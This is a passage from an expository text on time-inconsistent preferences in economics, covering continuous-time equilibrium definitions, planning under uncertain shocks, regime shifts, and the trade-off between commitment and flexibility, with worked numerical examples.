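In the three-date example, each self's decision is clear. In continuous time, each self acts for only an instant, and one instant's spending has no effect on the stock. No self would ever have a reason to change its behaviour, so any strategy would seem to be an equilibrium.

Ekeland and Lazrak (2006), in *Being serious about non-commitment*, avoid this by letting the planner at each moment commit for a very short time. Let σ be a rule that gives spending for every date t and stock k. Let J(t, k; σ) be the total utility of following the rule from then on, as judged by the planner at t. Now suppose this planner spends at some other rate, c, for a time ε, after which later selves follow σ. Call this altered rule σ_ε. The rule σ is an equilibrium if, for every t, k and c,

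lim sup (as ε → 0) of [J(t, k; σ_ε) − J(t, k; σ)]/ε ≤ 0.

The gain shrinks to zero as the interval does, so the definition must divide it by ε to test whether the gain per unit of time is ever positive. Ekeland and Lazrak compare each self to a trader in a perfectly competitive market, who is too small to affect prices alone, although a group of traders can.

Ekeland and Lazrak show that in equilibrium, the marginal utility of spending equals the marginal value of the stock at every date, as in the bill case. Here, though, the present self bases that value on what later selves will actually do. The equation for the value therefore contains a term that depends on the whole future path, and it reduces to the standard equation of dynamic programming only under exponential discounting. In equilibrium, a saver with logarithmic utility and an infinite horizon spends total wealth, including the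 present value of future wages, divided by the total weight on the future. This is the continuous version of Pollak's result. They also show that the naive strategy is not an equilibrium unless utility is logarithmic.

Björk and co-authors extended the definition to problems with random shocks. They also cover planners whose inconsistency does not come from discounting, such as an investor who wants high average final wealth but dislikes its variance. According to He and Zhou, these planners have to solve a system of equations, called the extended HJB equation, instead of a single equation.

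The definition is slightly too lenient. If spending differently for a time ε brings a gain of ε², the gain per unit of time is ε, which goes to zero as ε shrinks, so the rule passes the test even though the planner would be better off breaking it. Some researchers therefore require a strong equilibrium, in which no deviation brings any gain when ε is small enough. He and Jiang found that no strong equilibrium exists in three well-known consumption and investment problems, and proposed a definition between the two in strictness.

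Accounts also differ on which situations the rule has to cover. Pollak's version requires each self's choice to be best whatever earlier selves have done. Peleg and Yaari argued in 1973 that it only needs to be best along the path the planner actually follows. The difference matters if something unexpected happens. For a present-biased planner who meets an unforeseen bill, a rule of Pollak's kind specifies spending two-thirds of what remains at date 1, whereas Peleg and Yaari's version need not specify any choice for that amount.

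### When there is no good equilibrium

Backward induction sometimes produces no answer. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) gives an example with four dates, based on one by Peleg and Yaari. Utility is the amount consumed, and at each date the planner gives the present a weight of 1 and every later date a weight of 1/2.

- At date 0, the planner chooses a number γ between 0.4 and 0.8, and consumes 1 − γ.
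- At date 1, the planner either consumes 0.4, followed by 1 at each of dates 2 and 3, or consumes 1 and has a further choice at date 2.
- The further choice is between γ at date 2 with nothing at date 3, and nothing at date 2 with 1 at date 3.

At date 2, the planner takes γ if it is more than 1/2 and otherwise waits for the 1. At date 1, consuming 0.4, then 1, then 1 is worth 1.4. If γ is more than 1/2, consuming 1 immediately is worth 1 + γ/2, which is no more than 1.4, so the planner is willing to wait. If γ is 1/2 or less, consuming 1 immediately is worth 1.5, so the planner does that.

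The date-0 planner wants the date-1 planner to wait, so γ must be above 1/2. But a higher γ means less consumption at date 0. As γ falls towards 1/2, the date-0 planner's utility rises towards 1.7. At 1/2 it drops to 1.5, and for smaller values it never exceeds 1.6. For any γ above 1/2, a slightly smaller value that is still above 1/2 gives higher utility, so there is no best choice.

Gul and Pesendorfer prove that this difficulty is general. If consumption can vary continuously and the planner wants to commit even when little is at stake, as a present-biased planner does, then a continuous model that handles every possible set of options can have at most three dates of consumption. The six-date calculation above is still sound, because Groneck and colleagues show that the solution is unique for isoelastic utility and a fixed stock over any finite number of dates. The difficulty arises when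 small changes in what one self leaves can make a later self switch abruptly between very different options.

Peleg and Yaari's remedy was to let each self's behaviour depend on the options that earlier selves had faced, but then tiny changes often make behaviour jump. Gul and Pesendorfer prefer to approximate the sophisticated planner by someone who could resist temptation but gives in because resisting is very unpleasant. They show that no finite set of observed choices could distinguish this person from a sophisticated planner.

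There can also be too many equilibria. In a standard growth model, Ekeland and Lazrak find that non-exponential discounting leaves the long-run level of capital undetermined within a range, which narrows to a single point as discounting approaches the exponential form. Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, argues that consistent planning therefore needs a stricter notion of equilibrium, and connects the problem to that of a group whose members can renegotiate their agreements.

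Even a unique equilibrium may be a poor choice. In the present-bias case, the planner at every date would prefer the 54/40/26 compromise, discussed under resolute choice, to the sophisticated path. But the date-1 planner would not keep to it, so the date-0 planner cannot rely on it.

Zhang (2023), in *Is a Sophisticated Agent Always a Wise One?*, gives a continuous-time example in which the conflict is starker. The planner sets a control between −1 and 1 over one unit of time to minimise a cost. The only equilibrium is to leave the control at zero throughout, at a cost of zero. If all later selves are going to do nothing, any brief action by the present self can only add to the cost. But if the planner alternates between 1 and −1 in a particular pattern that speeds up towards the end, the remaining cost is below zero at every moment before the last, so every self but the final one would be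 better off.

Zhang argues that this outcome is harder to accept for one person than for two prisoners who cannot trust each other, because the planner has no reason to treat future selves as opponents. The argument is persuasive in Zhang's example, where all the selves would gain from cooperating, but less so in the running example, where the date-1 planner wants to spend more than the compromise allows. Zhang does not claim that the alternating pattern is the best available, and leaves open how to find a consistent strategy that does not leave every self worse off. The naive strategy can fail in the same way. In another of Zhang's examples, a naive planner always ends up with a cost a fifth higher than a simple alternative would give.

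### An insurer planning its dividends

*Equilibrium Policy on Dividend and Capital Injection under Time-inconsistent Preferences* (Hu and Zhou, 2025) applies the continuous-time definition to an insurance company. The company's surplus grows on average but fluctuates randomly, and the company fails if its surplus reaches zero. Shareholders can take dividends or inject capital, each up to a maximum rate, and each unit of capital they inject costs them more than one unit. They want to maximise expected discounted dividends, minus the cost of injections, until the company fails.

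The shareholders do not discount exponentially. Hu and Zhou solve the problem in full for a mixture of exponential discount functions, which can represent a group of shareholders with different discount rates. Such a group would keep revising its dividend policy, for the reason Millner and Heal identified in groups that weight their members equally at every date. Hu and Zhou therefore look for a policy the shareholders would still be willing to follow at later dates.

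The equilibrium depends on the marginal value of the surplus. If one more unit of surplus is worth more to shareholders than the cost of injecting it, they inject capital at the maximum rate. If it is worth less than a unit of dividends, they take dividends at the maximum rate. In between, they do neither. Hu and Zhou prove that the marginal value falls as the surplus grows, so shareholders inject capital when the surplus is below a lower threshold and take dividends when it is above an upper one.

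In numerical examples, shareholders never inject capital if doing so costs too much, even when the company is close to ruin. If the maximum dividend rate is low, they take dividends all the time, whatever the risk of bankruptcy. Because injections also have a maximum rate, the company can still fail while shareholders are putting money in.

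## Planning for a change whose date or size is uncertain

A planner who knows from the start that the bill is coming spends 33.3 at every date, and one who has never thought of it spends 40 and then has to cut back. Most planners know only that a bill of 20 may arrive at date 1, and have some idea how likely it is.

Suppose the chance is 1/2. As before, the calculation starts at the end. A planner who reaches date 1 with W, and only then learns whether there is a bill, will split whatever is left equally between the two remaining dates. That is worth −4/W without the bill and −4/(W − 20) with it. The date-0 planner weights the two values by their probabilities and maximises

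−1/c₀ − ½ · 4/(120 − c₀) − ½ · 4/(100 − c₀).

The best c₀ satisfies

1/c₀² = 2/(120 − c₀)² + 2/(100 − c₀)²,

which gives spending of about 36.0. The planner then has 84 at date 1, and spends 42 at each remaining date if there is no bill, or 32 at each if there is one. Spending jumps at date 1 either way, because either outcome is news.

| Probability of the bill | Spending at date 0 | At dates 1 and 2, without the bill | At dates 1 and 2, with the bill |
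|---|---|---|---|
| Tending to 0 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 39.0 | 40.5 | 30.5 |
| 0.25 | 37.8 | 41.1 | 31.1 |
| 0.5 | 36.0 | 42.0 | 32.0 |
| 0.75 | 34.6 | 42.7 | 32.7 |
| Tending to 1 | 33.3 | 43.3 | 33.3 |

As the probability of the bill approaches zero, the path when it arrives anyway approaches 40/30/30, the same as the naive planner's. As the probability approaches one, the path approaches that of the planner who knew the bill was coming.

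A bill of 20 with probability 1/2 costs 10 on average, but the planner spends 0.7 less at date 0 than the 36.7 they would spend if facing a certain bill of 10. Economists call this extra saving precautionary saving. Marginal utility, 1/c², rises steeply as consumption falls, so money is worth much more than usual if the bill comes and only slightly less than usual if it doesn't. The same reasoning applies to a bill of uncertain size, with one term in the formula for each possible amount. A bill of 40 with probability 1/4 also costs 10 on average, but it cuts date-0 spending to 33.8.

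### What foresight is worth

Muttoni (2023), in *Multi-stage optimal control problems with stochastic switching times*, classifies planners who face a random change by whether they allow for it beforehand (anticipating) and whether they adjust after it happens (responsive). The table applies the four combinations to the bill with probability 1/2. The score of an uncertain plan is the constant consumption that the date-0 planner would rate as highly as the whole gamble.

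| Planner | Path without the bill | Path with the bill | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipates and responds | 36/42/42 | 36/32/32 | 36.22 |
| Responds only (naive) | 40/40/40 | 40/30/30 | 36.00 |
| Anticipates only | 35.4/35.4/49.1 | 35.4/35.4/29.1 | 35.81 |
| Neither | 40/40/40 | 40/40/20 | 34.29 |

In this example, being able to respond to the change is worth more than anticipating it. Muttoni does not solve the problem for a planner who anticipates the change but cannot respond, so it is unclear how general this ranking is. Under continuous timing risk, such a planner would spend longer on a fixed path that no longer suited the new conditions, which suggests that the ranking is not unusual.

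Planners who anticipate a change do better on average, but not every time. If the bill never comes, the naive path of 40/40/40 scores 40, while 36/42/42 scores 39.79. Muttoni finds that a myopic planner also does better when a harmful change arrives late, because the anticipating planner has spent a long time preparing for a short bad period. She adds that this doesn't justify myopia when the planner can influence the risk, since a myopic planner does nothing to delay the change, which therefore tends to come sooner. In her advertising model, high demand can trigger a sudden rise in production costs, and a firm that anticipates the rise advertises less beforehand. In her epidemic model, a government that expects a vaccine imposes a stricter lockdown than one that does not.

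### When the date is uncertain

*Timing Risk* (Cottle Hunt and Caliendo, 2022) gives a general method for a change that can happen at any moment but only once, such as an inheritance, the death of a spouse or a cut in public pensions. The method does not suit recurring events such as unemployment. It works the same way for changes to the stock itself, as in a stock market crash, and for changes to how the stock grows from then on, as with a payroll tax.

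Let Φ(t) be the probability that the shock has happened by date t, and let φ(t) be its density, so the probability that the shock arrives between t and t + dt is about φ(t)·dt for small dt. The planner has a stock k(t), which changes at the rate g(t, c, k), and stops planning at date T.

1. Solve the problem that begins when the shock arrives, for every date t and every stock k the planner might then have. Call the resulting total utility U₂(t, k).
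2. Choose spending before the shock to maximise expected utility, ∫ {[1 − Φ(t)] · u(t, c(t)) + φ(t) · U₂(t, k(t))} dt.

The planner gets the utility of pre-shock spending at date t only if the shock has not yet come, which has probability 1 − Φ(t). If it comes at t, the planner gets U₂ instead. The uncertain problem has now become an ordinary one with no randomness in it, and its Hamiltonian is

H = [1 − Φ(t)] · u(t, c) + φ(t) · U₂(t, k) + μ(t) · g(t, c, k),

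where μ(t) is the marginal value of the stock. The best path satisfies ∂H/∂c = 0 and dμ/dt = −∂H/∂k.

The planner also needs a condition at the end. If the shock may never come, the pre-shock plan has to run to T and use up the stock. If the shock is certain to come by some earlier date t′, the stock at t′ is free, and the usual condition is μ(t′) = 0. This condition doesn't determine spending at t′, because 1 − Φ(t′) is also zero, so every level of spending satisfies ∂H/∂c = 0 at that date. Cottle Hunt and Caliendo therefore use L'Hôpital's rule to take the limit as t approaches t′. For a saver, the marginal utility of spending just before t′ must then equal the marginal value of money just after the shock. The same condition applies to a switch at a known date, which makes sense because a shock that has not come before t′ has a known date.

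For a saver with no interest and no discounting, the conditions combine into

u″(c) · dc/dt = h(t) · [u′(c) − ∂U₂/∂k],

where h(t) = φ(t)/[1 − Φ(t)] is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the shock arrives now if it has not arrived already. If the shock would make money more valuable, the bracket is negative. Since u″ is negative too, spending rises for as long as the shock stays away. The formula rarely has an explicit solution, so Cottle Hunt and Caliendo guess the initial level of spending, follow the path forward, check whether it meets the end condition, and adjust the guess.

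### Why the planner does not abandon this plan

Suppose the bill of 20 is equally likely to arrive at date 1, at date 2, or never. The best contingent plan is to spend 34.7 at date 0. If the bill comes at date 1, the planner spends 32.7 at each remaining date. If not, the planner spends 35.8 at date 1, and then 29.5 at date 2 if the bill comes or 49.5 if it doesn't.

If date 1 passes without a bill, two possibilities remain. They were equally likely to begin with, so the chance of a bill at date 2 is now 1/2. A planner who starts afresh with 85.3 and this new probability again chooses 35.8.

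The general proof takes three steps. Suppose the shock has not arrived by date t₀. By Bayes' rule, the density of its arrival at a later date t is now φ(t)/[1 − Φ(t₀)], and the probability that it will not have arrived by t is [1 − Φ(t)]/[1 − Φ(t₀)]. Putting these into the objective gives

1/[1 − Φ(t₀)] · ∫ {[1 − Φ(t)] · u(t, c(t)) + φ(t) · U₂(t, k(t))} dt, from t₀ onwards.

This is the remaining part of the original objective multiplied by a constant that the planner can no longer affect, so the same path maximises both. If some other path from t₀ were better, the date-0 planner could have improved the original plan by including it. Cottle Hunt and Caliendo end this argument by calling the solution "time inconsistent", but this is a slip, since the argument shows the opposite and they call the solution time-consistent in their introduction.

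The result is compatible with Strotz's theorem, even though the term 1 − Φ(t) multiplies utility just as a discount function does and need not be exponential. These weights belong to calendar dates, and the planner updates them by dividing them all by the same number, so their ratios stay the same. Strotz's inconsistent planner instead restarts the same discount function at each new date. A planner who treated the probabilities of the bill's arrival that way would still put the chance of its arriving at the next date at 1/3, and would spend 37.4 at date 1 instead of 35.8.

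The proof covers only the uncertainty. A present-biased planner who updates probabilities correctly will still want to bring spending forward at date 1. *Optimal Production Planning Under Macroeconomic Regime Switches* (Covei, 2026) extends the consistent case to recurring changes. It models a firm whose economy alternates between expansion and recession at known average rates. The firm follows a rule that gives a production rate for each inventory level in each phase. If it discounts at a single constant rate, it never wants to depart from this rule, which already allows for the next switch. If recessions become more frequent, the firm corrects its inventory less aggressively during expansions.

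### Learning the date in advance

Sometimes planners learn about a change before it takes effect. A central bank might say that in six weeks it will announce how long its current policy will last. After the announcement, the planner knows the switching date and plans around it. Before the announcement, the planner chooses spending so that the marginal value of the stock at the announcement equals its average over all the dates that might be announced. Cottle Hunt and Caliendo point out that the planner changes course at the announcement rather than waiting for the change itself.

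The value of earlier news is easy to calculate if the bill comes due at date 2 with probability 1/2 and only the date of the news varies.

| When the planner learns whether there is a bill | Spending at date 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Date 0 | 33.3 or 40 | 36.36 |
| Date 1 | 36.0 | 36.22 |
| Date 2 | 35.4 | 35.81 |
| Date 2, but insured at a fair price | 36.7 | 36.67 |

A planner who expects to hear at date 1 instead of date 2 spends more at date 0, 36.0 instead of 35.4. *Optimal consumption and the timing of the resolution of uncertainty* (2020) shows that, if the interest rate equals the discount rate, the prospect of information raises current spending if and only if marginal utility is convex, as 1/c² is. Earlier news lets the planner spread the adjustment over more dates, so a smaller reserve is enough.

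Insurance is worth more than early news, because news only helps the planner adjust to a loss. A planner who would otherwise learn about the loss at date 1 would give up about 0.4% of consumption to know at date 0, and about 1.2% for full insurance. Both amounts are larger for retirement. In *The Welfare Cost of Retirement Uncertainty*, Caliendo, Casanova and colleagues estimate that the gap between expected and actual retirement dates has a standard deviation of 4.28 to 6.92 years. In their model, people would give up 2.6% to 5.7% of lifetime consumption to insure this risk fully, and 1.9% to 4.0% to know at age 23 when they will retire.

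In *The Cost of Uncertainty About the Timing of Social Security Reform*, Caliendo, Gorry and Slavov estimate that not knowing when and how the US pension system will change costs people who save optimally a few hundredths of a percent of lifetime consumption, but can cost people who do not save more than 1%. Non-savers lose more because they have no savings to absorb the news, so their consumption changes by the full change in their pension.

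### When there are no probabilities to use

The consistency proof depends on Bayes' rule, which requires probabilities. A planner without them might prepare for the worst case. Cottle Hunt and Caliendo show that if the change does lasting damage, the worst case is that it happens now. The planner therefore plans for an immediate shock, sees a moment later that none has occurred, and plans again on the same assumption. Until the shock arrives, actual spending consists of the first instant of each plan, as it does for Strotz's spendthrift.

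For example, suppose that a new charge of 20 per date may start at date 1, start at date 2 or never start.

| When the charge starts | Planner who prepares for the worst | Score | Planner who expects no charge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date 1 | 26.7/26.7/26.7 | 26.67 | 40/20/20 | 24.00 |
| Date 2 | 26.7/36.7/36.7 | 32.59 | 40/40/20 | 30.00 |
| Never | 26.7/36.7/56.7 | 36.40 | 40/40/40 | 40.00 |

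The cautious planner does better whenever the charge comes, but if it never does, spending more than doubles between date 0 and date 2 because the plan was too pessimistic twice. If the possible change is a good one, the worst case is that it never happens, so the cautious planner's forecast is correct until the change arrives, and the plan needs only one revision.

Cottle Hunt and Caliendo call the bad-news case time inconsistent because the planner follows each plan only at the moment of making it. The inconsistency is mild, since a date-0 planner with the same pessimistic rule would also have raised spending to 36.7 on hearing that no charge had come at date 1.

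A sharper conflict arises if the planner has several sets of probabilities and cannot choose between them. Suppose an early forecaster says the bill of 20 will arrive at date 1 with probability 90%, and otherwise never. A late forecaster says it cannot arrive at date 1 but has a 50% chance of arriving at date 2. The planner wants the contingent plan with the highest expected utility under whichever forecast is worse for that plan.

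At date 0, the early forecast is the worse one. Under that forecast, no bill can come after date 1, so the best plan is to spend 33.8 and, if date 1 brings no bill, split the remaining 86.2 equally. The same plan has a higher expected utility if the late forecaster is right, so the planner has no reason to change it. But once date 1 brings no bill, a bill is still possible only under the late forecast, and the planner now prefers to spend 36.3 instead of the 43.1 that the plan specified for this case.

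Auster and Kellner (2023), in *Timing decisions under model uncertainty*, study the same conflict in decisions about when to act before an uncertain time limit. A planner who is unsure only about how much time remains acts as soon as acting is optimal under any one plausible model, even if the best initial plan was to wait. If the payoff from acting is also uncertain, the planner often wants to wait longer than first intended. As in the bill example, the plan changes because the worst-case model can change as time passes and the planner updates.

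Choosing probabilities removes the conflict, even if the choice is fairly arbitrary. A planner who trusted the two forecasters equally would put the chance of a bill at date 2 at 25% initially, and at about 45% if no bill came at date 1. The consistency proof would then apply, but the planner would have to act as if he or she knew more than the evidence supports.

### Is a surprise just a very unlikely event?

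In the first table, the path after a very unlikely bill was the same as the path after a completely unexpected one only because the planner could not buy insurance. With insurance at a fair price, the planner spends (120 − 20p)/3 at every date whether or not the bill arrives, where p is the probability of the bill. As p tends to 0, the path after the bill tends to 40/40/40 instead of 40/30/30.

Mukoyama proves the corresponding result for a market. In his example of a transfer between two groups, suppose each group normally receives 1 and the transfer is 0.2.

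| Probability people give the transfer | Consumption after it, with insurance on sale | Consumption after it, without |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 and 1.01 | 0.8 and 1.2 |
| 1% | 0.999 and 1.001 | 0.8 and 1.2 |
| Tending to 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.8 and 1.2 |
| Never considered | No such insurance exists | 0.8 and 1.2 |

If the change has a 1% probability, the group that would lose from it pays about 0.002 for insurance that pays out 0.199. The other group is happy to sell this insurance because it would pay out only when it had just received a windfall.

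The effects of a shock also depend on the contracts already in place. Suppose instead that the group that stands to lose has nothing in the first period and 2 in the second, while the other group has 2 and then nothing. The first group borrows 1 from the second, so both groups expect to consume 1 in each period. If the loan must be repaid whatever happens, the surprise again leaves the borrowers with 0.8 and the lenders with 1.2 in the second period. If the loan is repayable only in the normal state, the borrowers repay nothing after the surprise and have 1.8, while the lenders have 0.2.

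Calling a surprise "a very unlikely event" is incomplete, because a surprise also implies that nobody could make arrangements for it in advance. An economist who means this should say so. For example, Guerrieri and colleagues describe the shock in their model of COVID-19 as unexpected, but one version of the model lets people insure against it. Mukoyama argues that the shock in this version has a vanishingly small probability and is not a true surprise.

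People may lack insurance against an event they have thought of. Mukoyama cites Dye's 1985 work on contracts in which each extra contingency is costly to write down, so the parties leave some out. But no price or premium would have brought an event nobody had conceived of into the contract. The theories mentioned earlier, in which people move down a list of hypotheses or rescale their old probabilities, describe what to do after discovering such an event.

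In 1979 the economist David Kreps studied people who choose between sets of future options without saying what might happen. If they never object to having more options, and satisfy one further condition, they behave as if they had a private list of possible future tastes and chose the set that was best on average. He later applied the idea to unforeseen contingencies. In the running example, suppose a bank offers a bonus of 0.1 for locking away 40 until date 2. A planner who refuses because of a vague feeling that something might come up behaves as if a bill of 20 at date 1 had a probability of at least 0.75%. Such a planner can prepare sensibly without naming the danger, although the theory does not show whether the feeling is justified.

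### The threat of collapse

Some possible shocks make the planner save less, unlike those considered so far. Suppose that the planner faces no bill but has a 1/2 chance of dying before date 1. The weights on dates 1 and 2 fall to 1/2, and the planner spends 49.7 at date 0, compared with 36.0 under an equal threat of a bill. The formula for spending under a hazard rate explains the difference through the value of leftover money, which a bill raises and death reduces to zero.

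A threat to the savings themselves can either raise or lower spending at date 0. With a 1/2 chance of losing half of all savings at date 1, the planner in the running example cuts date-0 spending from 40 to 34.8. If utility were proportional to the square root of consumption, the same threat would raise it from 40 to 48.8, because this planner minds uneven consumption less and would rather spend the money before it can be lost.

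Environmental economists face this question when a lake, a fishery or the climate may shift abruptly into a worse state, which they call a regime shift. De Zeeuw and Zemel (2012), in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, model an economy that benefits from emissions but suffers damage proportional to the square of the accumulated pollution. At some point the damage coefficient jumps permanently to a higher level. If the jump happens at a known pollution level that the economy would otherwise exceed, the best policy is to emit less from the start, even when the threshold is so low that crossing it is worthwhile.

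If the jump is random and more pollution makes it more likely, the best policy is again to emit less. When the risk depends strongly on pollution, emissions should be even lower than they would be after the jump, because cutting them also delays the jump. But several earlier models assume a "doomsday" in which everything of value disappears. The hazard rate then adds to the discount rate, as with the threat of death, and a constant hazard leads to higher emissions. If the hazard rises with pollution, the higher effective discount rate favors emitting more, while the chance to reduce the hazard favors emitting less. De Zeeuw and Zemel reproduce both results in one model by changing what the economy loses.

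The same distinction matters for harvesting. Arvaniti, Krishnamurthy and Crépin (2023), in *Time-consistent renewable resource management with present bias and regime shifts*, summarise the results that Polasky and colleagues reached in 2011 for a resource such as a fishery:

| | The shift slows the stock's growth | The shift destroys the stock |
|---|---|---|
| Harvesting affects the risk | Harvest less | Could go either way |
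| Harvesting does not affect the risk | No change | Harvest more |

These results assume that the benefit is proportional to the harvest. Later work that assumed diminishing marginal utility found that even the top-left case does not guarantee caution.

Arvaniti and colleagues add present bias. In their model, a series of regulators manages a resource whose growth is random and much slower when the stock is below a known threshold. Growth can recover if the stock rises again. Each regulator wants the next to leave more of the resource than the next will choose to, but none can bind a successor. The researchers therefore look for a policy that every regulator will follow if the others do, and they prove that exactly one exists. Under this policy, extraction rises with the stock, the degree of present bias and the threshold.

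In the model of Arvaniti and colleagues, a higher threshold makes the bad state more likely, yet it leads regulators to extract more. This is because the model assumes that the higher the threshold, the less each unit left unextracted adds to the future stock. Arvaniti and colleagues note that the result also holds without present bias, although the abstract could suggest that present bias is responsible, because it contrasts the finding with the caution often found under exponential discounting.

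Present bias does raise extraction at any given threshold, and their explanation also fits the running example. A regulator who leaves one more unit values it at

βδ · (1 − a′) + δ · a′,

where β is a factor of at most 1 that scales down all future utility (a lower β means a stronger present bias), δ is the ordinary discount factor, and a′ is the share of the extra unit that the next regulator will leave in turn. The less the successor is expected to save, the less it is worth leaving anything. In the present-bias case, β is 1/4, δ is 1, and the date-1 planner saves a third of any extra money, so the factor is 1/4 · 2/3 + 1/3 = 1/2. Spending at date 1 should then be √(1/2), or 0.71, times spending at date 0, which matches the sophisticated path of 58.23 and 41.18.

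A present-biased planner still responds to a threat. A sophisticated one who sees a 1/2 chance of the bill cuts date-0 spending from 58.2 to 52.1, a slightly larger proportional cut than the unbiased planner's, from 40 to 36.0.

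## Choosing between freedom and commitment when shocks are possible

The table compares the strategies across the three cases. In the last column, the planner must split whatever is left equally between the remaining dates, which is the rule found earlier by working backwards.

| Case | Sophisticated | Naive | Committed to the date-0 path | Committed to the equal-split rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
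| Bill | 33.33 | 32.73 | 30 | 32.73 |
| Impatience | 36.95 | 36.92 | 40 | 40 |
| Present-bias | 42.39 | 42.35 | 45 | 45 |

As before, scores can be compared only within a row. In the bill case the world changes, so knowing about the bill in advance works best, being free to respond comes next, and the rigid path does worst. In the other two cases, where the planner changes, the rigid path does best by the date-0 planner's standards, and foresight without a way to commit adds only 0.03 or 0.04.

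A planner at date 0 usually doesn't know which row will apply, and more than one may apply at once.

### A present-biased planner meets the bill

Suppose the present-biased planner has spent 60 at date 0 and a bill for 20 arrives at date 1, leaving 40.

| At date 1 the planner | Spending at dates 1 and 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| chooses freely | 26.67/13.33 | 33.49 |
| keeps to the path | 30/10 | 30 |
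| follows the equal-split rule | 20/20 | 36 |

Without the bill, the rigid path yields 45, compared with 42.35 under freedom. With the bill, freedom is better, because even a present-biased planner leaves more for date 2 than the rigid path does.

Whether to adopt the rigid path therefore depends on how likely the bill is. Date-0 spending is the same either way, and the date-0 planner weights dates 1 and 2 equally, so we only need to compare 1/c₁ + 1/c₂, where a lower total is better.

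- Without the bill, the path gives 1/30 + 1/30 and freedom gives 1/40 + 1/20. The path is better by 1/120.
- With the bill, the path gives 1/30 + 1/10 and freedom gives 3/80 + 3/40. Freedom is better by 1/48.

If the bill has probability p, the path is the better choice when (1 − p)/120 is greater than p/48, or when p is below 2/7 (about 29%).

The threshold depends strongly on the size of the bill. After a bill of 15, a free planner would spend 30 and keep 15, as the rigid path requires, so for any smaller bill the path is better no matter how likely the bill is. For a bill of 25, the path is better only if the probability of the bill is below about 7%.

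The equal-split rule scores the same as the rigid path if there is no bill and higher than both alternatives if there is one. When the bill arrives, a planner who adopted the rule without anticipating it scores 36. A present-biased planner who anticipated the bill but could not bind their later self would follow the path 48.5/34.3/17.2 and score only 35.32.

### When only the later planner sees the shock

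The rule is hard to enforce because the enforcer has to know how much money is left. Suppose the bill arrives with probability 1/2 and only the date-1 planner knows whether it has come. A bank enforcing the rule would require savings of 30 without a bill and 20 with one. But a present-biased planner with no bill would like to spend 40 and save 20, and so would claim to have received one.

A bank can enforce a savings floor without evidence of the bill. A present-biased planner who must save at least 22.5 will save exactly that, spending 37.5 at date 1 without the bill and 17.5 with it. Over the whole gamble, the floor scores 39.21, compared with 36 for the rigid path, 37.40 for complete freedom and 40 for the rule that the bank cannot enforce.

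Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, give the general theory of this trade-off. In their model a person divides a sum y between spending now, c, and savings, k, with no interest. Just before choosing, the person learns θ, which measures how urgently they need to spend now. The later self chooses to maximise

θU(c) + βW(k),

where U and W are the utilities of spending and saving, and β below 1 represents temptation. The earlier self wants the same person to maximise θU(c) + W(k). Both agree that needs should count, and they disagree only about β. The earlier self can't see θ, but can decide in advance which divisions of y to allow.

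The model rules out insurance, so the earlier self cannot move money from times of low need to times of high need. If an outsider could verify θ, a contract could solve the problem by specifying the right division for each level of need.

The difficulty is that a tempted person with a small need behaves like an untempted person with a large one. A later self with need θ makes the same choices as the earlier self would with need θ/β. Take the present-bias case, where β is 1/4, and suppose the planner has 60 at date 1 and the need is equally likely to be ordinary (θ = 1) or pressing (θ = 4). The date-0 planner wants a 30/30 split when the need is ordinary and 40/20 when it is pressing. The date-1 planner wants 40/20 when the need is ordinary and 48/12 when it is pressing. So a date-1 planner with an ordinary need chooses the same split that the date-0 planner would want for a pressing one.

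The date-0 planner does best here by allowing a single division, about 36.8/23.2, in both situations. They would give up nearly 5 of the 60 to have this instead of complete freedom. If the pressing need were θ = 9, they would do better to allow a choice of two divisions, about 33.2/26.8 and 45.8/14.2, and nothing in between. A planner with the ordinary need is then just willing to take the first, because the second leaves so little for date 2. In general, with two possible needs, Amador and colleagues find that the date-0 planner should impose one division if β is no greater than the ratio of the lower need to the higher one, and otherwise should offer a choice.

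### Why a savings floor is often enough

With a continuous range of needs, the best plan is often simpler. The planner sets a minimum level of savings and allows any choice above it. Amador and colleagues explain why later selves with the greatest needs should all face the same limit. Let θ̄ be the highest possible need. A later self whose need is above βθ̄ chooses as if the need were greater than θ̄. The planner knows that such a need is impossible, so there is no reason to give later selves in this range any flexibility.

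The floor in fact binds some people with smaller needs too. The cutoff θₚ, the highest need at which the later self remains unconstrained, satisfies

θₚ/β = the average need among people with needs of θₚ or more.

The left side is the need that the person at the cutoff acts on. The right side is the average true need of everyone whom the floor limits to that person's choice.

Suppose θ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 2, and the planner in the running example has 60 to divide.

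| Strength of temptation | Least the planner must save | Chance that the floor doesn't bind |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.8 (mild) | 26.2 | 67% |
| β = 0.5 | 27.8 | 33% |
| β = 0.25 (as in the present-bias case) | 29.0 | 14% |

Amador and colleagues prove in general that the floor should be higher when the temptation is stronger. The planner can impose the floor alone by putting 29 into an account that pays out only at date 2.

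A floor is the best possible arrangement if and only if F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) rises with θ up to the cutoff, where f is the density of needs and F(θ) is the probability of a need no greater than θ. This means the density must not fall too steeply. For each 1% increase in θ, it may fall by at most about 2.3% when β = 1/4 and by at most 6% when β = 0.8. The condition therefore holds for almost any distribution when temptation is mild (β close to 1).

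The condition comes from the effect of forbidding a small range of divisions above the floor. Everyone who would have chosen a division in this gap moves to one of its edges. Those who end up saving more are better off by the earlier self's standard, and those who end up spending more are worse off. If the density falls steeply, most people in the gap have needs near its lower end and move towards saving, so the gap is an improvement. In the example with needs of 1 and 9, needs were concentrated at two points, and the best arrangement had a large gap.

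Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* (2013) corrects two of Amador and colleagues' 2006 results. The first was that, with two possible needs, the best arrangement never involves "money burning" (deliberately wasting some of the budget to discourage false claims). The second was that people with the highest needs always use up their whole budget. Ambrus and Egorov show that waste can be optimal in both cases. The theorem about when a floor is best does not depend on either result.

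The theory covers shocks to needs, but the bill is a loss of income. Amador and colleagues show that the two problems are identical if utility is exponential, because a loss of income then affects choices in the same way as an increase in need. With utility of −1/c the match is only approximate, and a floor set without allowing for bills can do harm. If the planner had locked away 29 and the bill for 20 then arrived, only 11 would be left for date 1, and the score would be 31.24, which is worse than under complete freedom. A floor therefore works well for shocks that the planner allowed for when setting it, but may work badly for an MIT shock.

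The floor remains the best arrangement over many periods if needs in one period are independent of needs in the next. Halac and Yared study the harder case in which shocks persist, with a present-biased government as the planner.

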